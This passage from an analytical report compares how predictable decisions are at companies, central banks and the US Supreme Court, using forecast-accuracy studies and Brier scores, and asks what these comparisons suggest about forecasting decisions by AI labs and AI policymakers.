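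A bigger problem for forecasters is that returns can be volatile even when decisions are predictable. A founder may announce a year ahead that the company will stake everything on a new product. The decision is then easy to forecast, but the stock still moves sharply when the product succeeds or fails. Raising volatility by 22% raises the variance by 49%, so even if unexpected decisions caused all of the extra variance, they would account for only a third of the total at a founder-run company.

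Cheng's measure of the accuracy of analysts' forecasts is the closest these studies come to measuring forecastability. The forecasts were more accurate for companies with larger boards. But analysts mostly forecast earnings, which depend on customers and competitors as well as on the company's decisions.

Adams and colleagues also warned against designing corporate governance around isolated cases of extreme performance. They found no evidence that powerful chief executives do worse on average, and noted that diluting a leader's power also makes spectacular success less likely.

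### How central banks decide and speak

Interest rate decisions allow a better test, because central bank committees face a similar question on a fixed schedule, and market prices show beforehand what investors expect. Bruegel's *An analysis of central bank decision-making* (2022) describes two traditional types of committee. Individualistic committees vote and publish each member's vote, while collegial ones usually decide together.

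Members also differ in how they speak in public. They may all convey the committee's shared view, or each may give their own. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2005), in *Communication and decision-making by central bank committees*, classified three central banks on both counts. Amato (2005), in *Discussion of "Communication and Decision-making by Central Bank Committees*, summarized their results on how well the public could see decisions coming:

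| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the committee decides | Collegially | Individually | Collegially |
| How members speak | Individually | Collegially | Collegially |
| Statements consistent with the policy change | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Average move in one-month interest rates on decision days | 5.6 basis points | 6.0 basis points | 3.6 basis points |

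A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and central banks usually change rates by 25 basis points. A small market move on the day of a decision means that investors had already guessed the outcome. The committee with individual votes surprised markets most, but the gap between it and the European Central Bank is only about a tenth of a normal rate change. Amato noted that the gap was statistically significant and asked whether it was economically important. Some of these market moves must also reflect other news from the same day.

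Ehrmann and Fratzscher concluded that the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank were equally predictable even though their members spoke very differently, and that there may be no single best approach. Amato objected that the results probably reflect how the committees decide more than how they communicate. If a committee decides collegially, an outsider probably needs to know only the view of its chair or president.

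Amato's objection matters for any comparison between committees and single executives. To a forecaster, a committee that follows its chair looks like one person who gives regular speeches. When members vote independently, investors may have to guess what the median member will do, though the Bank of England's record suggests that this does them little harm.

All three banks decide by committee, so they can't show how a true single decision-maker compares. New Zealand's central bank, where one person then made the decision, would have been a natural fourth case.

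### When committee members contradict each other

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee let its members voice their own views, so researchers could later measure how their disagreements affected forecasts. *Dispersed communication by central bank committees and the predictability of monetary policy* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2013) covers 80 meetings between February 1994 and May 2004. A few days before each meeting, Reuters asked a large number of investors and analysts what the committee would do. The surprise, meaning the gap between their average answer and the decision, averaged about 3.4 basis points.

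The survey's forecasts were good. Their average squared error, measured in quarter-point steps, was about 0.12, which is roughly comparable to a Brier score. Always predicting "no change" would have scored at least 0.33, because the committee changed rates at about a third of its meetings. So the survey did much better than assuming that tomorrow will be like today, which is the starting point under Allison's Model II. But rare surprises mattered a lot. The worst miss, half a percentage point at one meeting, accounts for about 40% of the total squared error.

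Ehrmann and Fratzscher then collected members' public statements between meetings from newswire reports and labeled each as pointing toward higher rates, lower rates or neither. They measured disagreement by comparing every pair of statements. The scale runs from 0, when all the statements agree, to 1, when they disagree as much as possible. For example, one statement for higher rates and one for lower gives 1, and two for higher rates and one neutral gives 0.5.

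Going from full agreement to full disagreement made the decision about five basis points more surprising. Average disagreement was 0.25, which added a little over one basis point to a typical surprise of 3.4 basis points. Ehrmann and Fratzscher attribute between a third and a half of markets' prediction errors to differences among members' statements. Each extra statement reduced the surprise by nearly one basis point if disagreement stayed the same.

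These estimates are uncertain for two reasons. When surprise was measured by the movement of interest-rate futures in the half hour after the announcement, full disagreement added only 1.2 basis points. Members may also contradict each other because the economy is giving mixed signals, which would make the decision hard to predict even if they all kept quiet. Ehrmann and Fratzscher adjusted for several signs of economic uncertainty and found much the same effect, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of disagreement from that of uncertainty.

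A forecaster doesn't need to know the cause, because contradictory statements are a warning either way. In the summer of 2025, for example, US officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Nvidia's chips were up for negotiation, and chip policy changed that July. But someone choosing how a lab's leaders should speak does need to know the cause. If disagreement only reflects a close decision, telling everyone to stick to one message would make the lab sound more predictable without making it so.

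Blinder, Ehrmann and Fratzscher surveyed research on central bank communication and concluded that it can make decisions more predictable, but that central banks have not agreed on the best way to communicate.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Central bankers want investors to anticipate their decisions. Judges don't give speeches about how they will vote, so the US Supreme Court is a harder test of forecasting.

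Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, compared predictions by 83 legal experts with those of a statistical model for the court's term that began in October 2002. Thirty-eight of the experts had clerked for a justice. Each expert predicted one or more cases in their own field and could read anything they liked. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party had appealed, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It was trained on all 628 cases that the same nine justices had previously decided together. Both sets of predictions were made before oral argument and posted online.

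The model correctly predicted whether the court would affirm or reverse in 75% of 68 cases, compared with 59% for the experts. But the experts did slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, getting 67.9% right compared with the model's 66.7%.

The experts predicted more individual votes correctly than the model but fewer case outcomes, because some votes matter more than others. They were best at predicting the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst at predicting those in the middle, above all Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. When a group of nine is divided, predicting its decision mostly means predicting one member. The model's method for O'Connor was much cruder. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, it predicted that she would vote to reverse. This rule failed in the case about race in law school admissions and worked in the one about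 undergraduate admissions, but over the whole term it predicted her votes more accurately than the experts did.

Detailed knowledge did help with technical questions. In a dispute over whether a company could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted that the court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues warned that 68 cases were too few for firm conclusions.

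Accuracy figures need a baseline. Over 35 recent terms the court reversed in 63% of cases, so someone who knew nothing about law and always guessed "reverse" would have been right more often than the experts were in 2002. The reversal rate in that term may have been different.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended the test to about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. For each term, their model used only data from earlier terms, averaging the predictions of many decision trees that were each built from a different sample of that data. It predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly, compared with 67.5% for the best simple baseline, which guesses whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms. The model therefore made only about a twelfth fewer errors than the baseline.

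That baseline is hard to beat because it drops old cases. For most of its history the court affirmed more often than it reversed, so a rule that counts every past case equally would still predict "affirm" today, and that rule has done badly for the last 50 years. Katz and colleagues found that a window of ten terms worked about best. Their model did well against the simple rules for more than a century, then did less well after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, and they thought the court had become less predictable. For a lab that rewrites its safety rules every few months, the best window is probably much shorter than ten years.

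Newer methods do better. For *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on 15 years of opinions, filings and oral arguments and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. A crowd of amateur and professional forecasters predicted more individual votes correctly, by 80% to 74%, but the model predicted more cases correctly. The 2002 contest showed the same pattern.

| Forecaster | Cases | Share of cases right | Brier score if equally confident every time |
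|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 2002 term | 59% | 0.24 |
| Statistical model | 2002 term | 75% | 0.19 |
| Most common recent outcome | 1816–2015 | 67.5% | 0.22 |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 70.2% | 0.21 |
| Human crowd | 2024 term | 76% | 0.18 |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 82% | 0.15 |

The last column assumes that each forecaster gives the same probability for every case, equal to their overall accuracy. A forecaster who can separate easy cases from hard ones would score better, and Stiglitz's model can. When it gives a prediction a 75% probability, it is right about 75% of the time. The court decides several dozen cases a term, so the model's lead over the crowd in 2024 amounts to about four cases.

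### Easy cases don't reach the court

The US Supreme Court's rulings are only moderately predictable, even though its nine justices publish every vote and long written reasons. Part of the explanation is again selection. The court receives thousands of petitions a year and in the decade before 2016 issued only 70 to 90 opinions a term. Someone who predicts that it will refuse any given petition will nearly always be right, but predicting how it will rule in the cases it accepts is much harder.

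The parties to a lawsuit also affect which cases reach court. In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that people tend to settle disputes when the winner is obvious, so the odds in cases that go to court are close to 50-50. Stiglitz found that most predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, with few sure losers.

AI decisions probably go through a similar filter, because forecasters are drawn to uncertain questions. Few outsiders ask whether a lab will release a model that is clearly safe, or set up a prediction market on a bill that has no chance of passing. Poor forecasting scores on the questions that do get asked are therefore weak evidence about how predictable a lab is in its ordinary work.

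Courts also come closest to offering evidence on steerability. In oral argument, lawyers try to change the justices' minds, and Stiglitz found that the model predicts votes better when it can read the transcripts. The gain was large for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and close to zero for Alito, Thomas and Barrett. This doesn't show that lawyers persuaded Jackson or Sotomayor, because the justices' questions may have revealed views they already held. None of the studies of companies, central banks or courts measured how much outside effort changes a decision.

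### Forecasts of AI decisions

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a date and a question precise enough to settle. Very few public forecasts about the decisions of AI labs and governments have all three. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, gave two such forecasts during the fight over the EU's AI Act, though he gave the first a few days afterwards, when he described how he had felt. For two California bills, one can calculate a forecast from the share of bills that Governor Newsom signed in 2024.

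| Date | Question | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 10, 2023 | Will the AI Act pass? | 0% to 10% (Zenner) | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| November 15, 2023 | Will negotiators finish it before the June 2024 elections? | 50% (Zenner) | 0.25 |
| September 2024 | Will Newsom sign SB 1047? | 84% (share of bills signed in 2024) | 0.71 |
| September 2025 | Will Newsom sign SB 53? | 84% (the same share) | 0.03 |

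The four scores average 0.45 at best, much worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. They don't show that AI decisions are unforecastable, because two of the forecasts came from one person in one week, and the other two concern bills that are famous partly because of the veto.

Prediction markets traded on Altman's return in November 2023, but a market's accuracy score depends on which day's price is used. A fair comparison has to set the time in advance, such as one week before each decision. That rule wouldn't have worked for Altman's return, because a week before it he hadn't been fired. People tend to open markets after something has gone wrong, so markets rarely cover the initial surprise.

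Other figures for the famous cases, such as a 1% chance of Altman's dismissal or a 2% chance of the export order against Anthropic, are estimates by people who already knew the outcome. They illustrate how the scoring works and what evidence was public at the time, but they can't establish that one type of decision is easier to forecast than another, because nobody can be sure what they would have estimated beforehand.

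Nobody seems to have published scores for forecasts of AI decisions grouped by who made the decision, and such a collection would need to be fairly large. Suppose the true average Brier score is 0.15 for forecasts of committees' decisions and 0.20 for forecasts of single executives' decisions, and that individual scores typically vary around those averages by about 0.18. A researcher would need about 200 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Five labs that each made 15 release decisions a year would take nearly three years to reach 200 in total, and those would have to be divided between the two kinds. Boards dismiss the heads of AI labs so rarely that no sample of that size will ever exist for those decisions.

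### How close are these fields to AI?

Decisions by companies, central banks and courts differ from decisions about AI in how often the same question comes up, whether the reasons are public, and how long the same people stay in charge.

| Field | How often the question recurs | Published reasons | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Constantly, but the studies see only the results | Few | Chief executives who had held the job for seven years on average |
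| Federal Reserve | Eight scheduled meetings a year | Statements and minutes | A committee that changes slowly |
| Supreme Court | Dozens of cases a term | Long opinions and every vote | The same nine justices from 1994 to 2005 |
| AI model releases | Every few weeks at a large lab | Some, at launch | Leaders and committees that can change within a year |
| Laws and orders on AI | A few a year | Often, but not always the real ones | Officials who change with elections |

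Model releases resemble interest-rate decisions most closely. Labs make these decisions on a rough schedule, have few usual options, and publish their reasons. Forecasters can reasonably expect ordinary releases to be fairly predictable, with most of the error coming from a few large misses, as it did with the Federal Reserve. The finding about contradictory statements probably applies too, since a lab's researchers, executives and spokespeople all talk to the press.

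Central banks try to be predictable because their decisions work partly through what investors expect, whereas an AI lab may want to surprise its rivals with a launch date. A lab can also drop a question entirely, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the Federal Reserve has to decide on interest rates at every meeting.

The court contest shows that a long record helps prediction, but few AI bodies will have one. The 2002 model, which beat the experts using six facts about each case, was built from 628 decisions by the same nine justices. A lab that releases a model every three weeks would need about 36 years to make that many release decisions, and the people and rules at labs change faster than the court's membership did. Expert judgment may therefore be more useful for predicting AI decisions than it was in the court contest.

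The company studies apply best to founder-led labs, but they measure results. They suggest that Meta or xAI will have more extreme results, both good and bad, than a company where several executives share power. They are much less useful for judging whether anyone could have predicted in 2024 that Meta would keep its best model closed.

None of the three fields is a good comparison for laws and presidential orders on AI. Each law or order is nearly unique, and the people who decide change every few years. The best available baseline may be the legislative record, such as the share of all bills that a governor signs. But the bills that make news are the contested ones, and that baseline would have made a signature look likely for SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed.

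Committees could improve this evidence most simply by publishing more. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its committee voted, and it is still nearly as predictable as other central banks. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee published its votes, even a year late, outsiders could learn which member is usually in the middle, which is what the Supreme Court experts got wrong.
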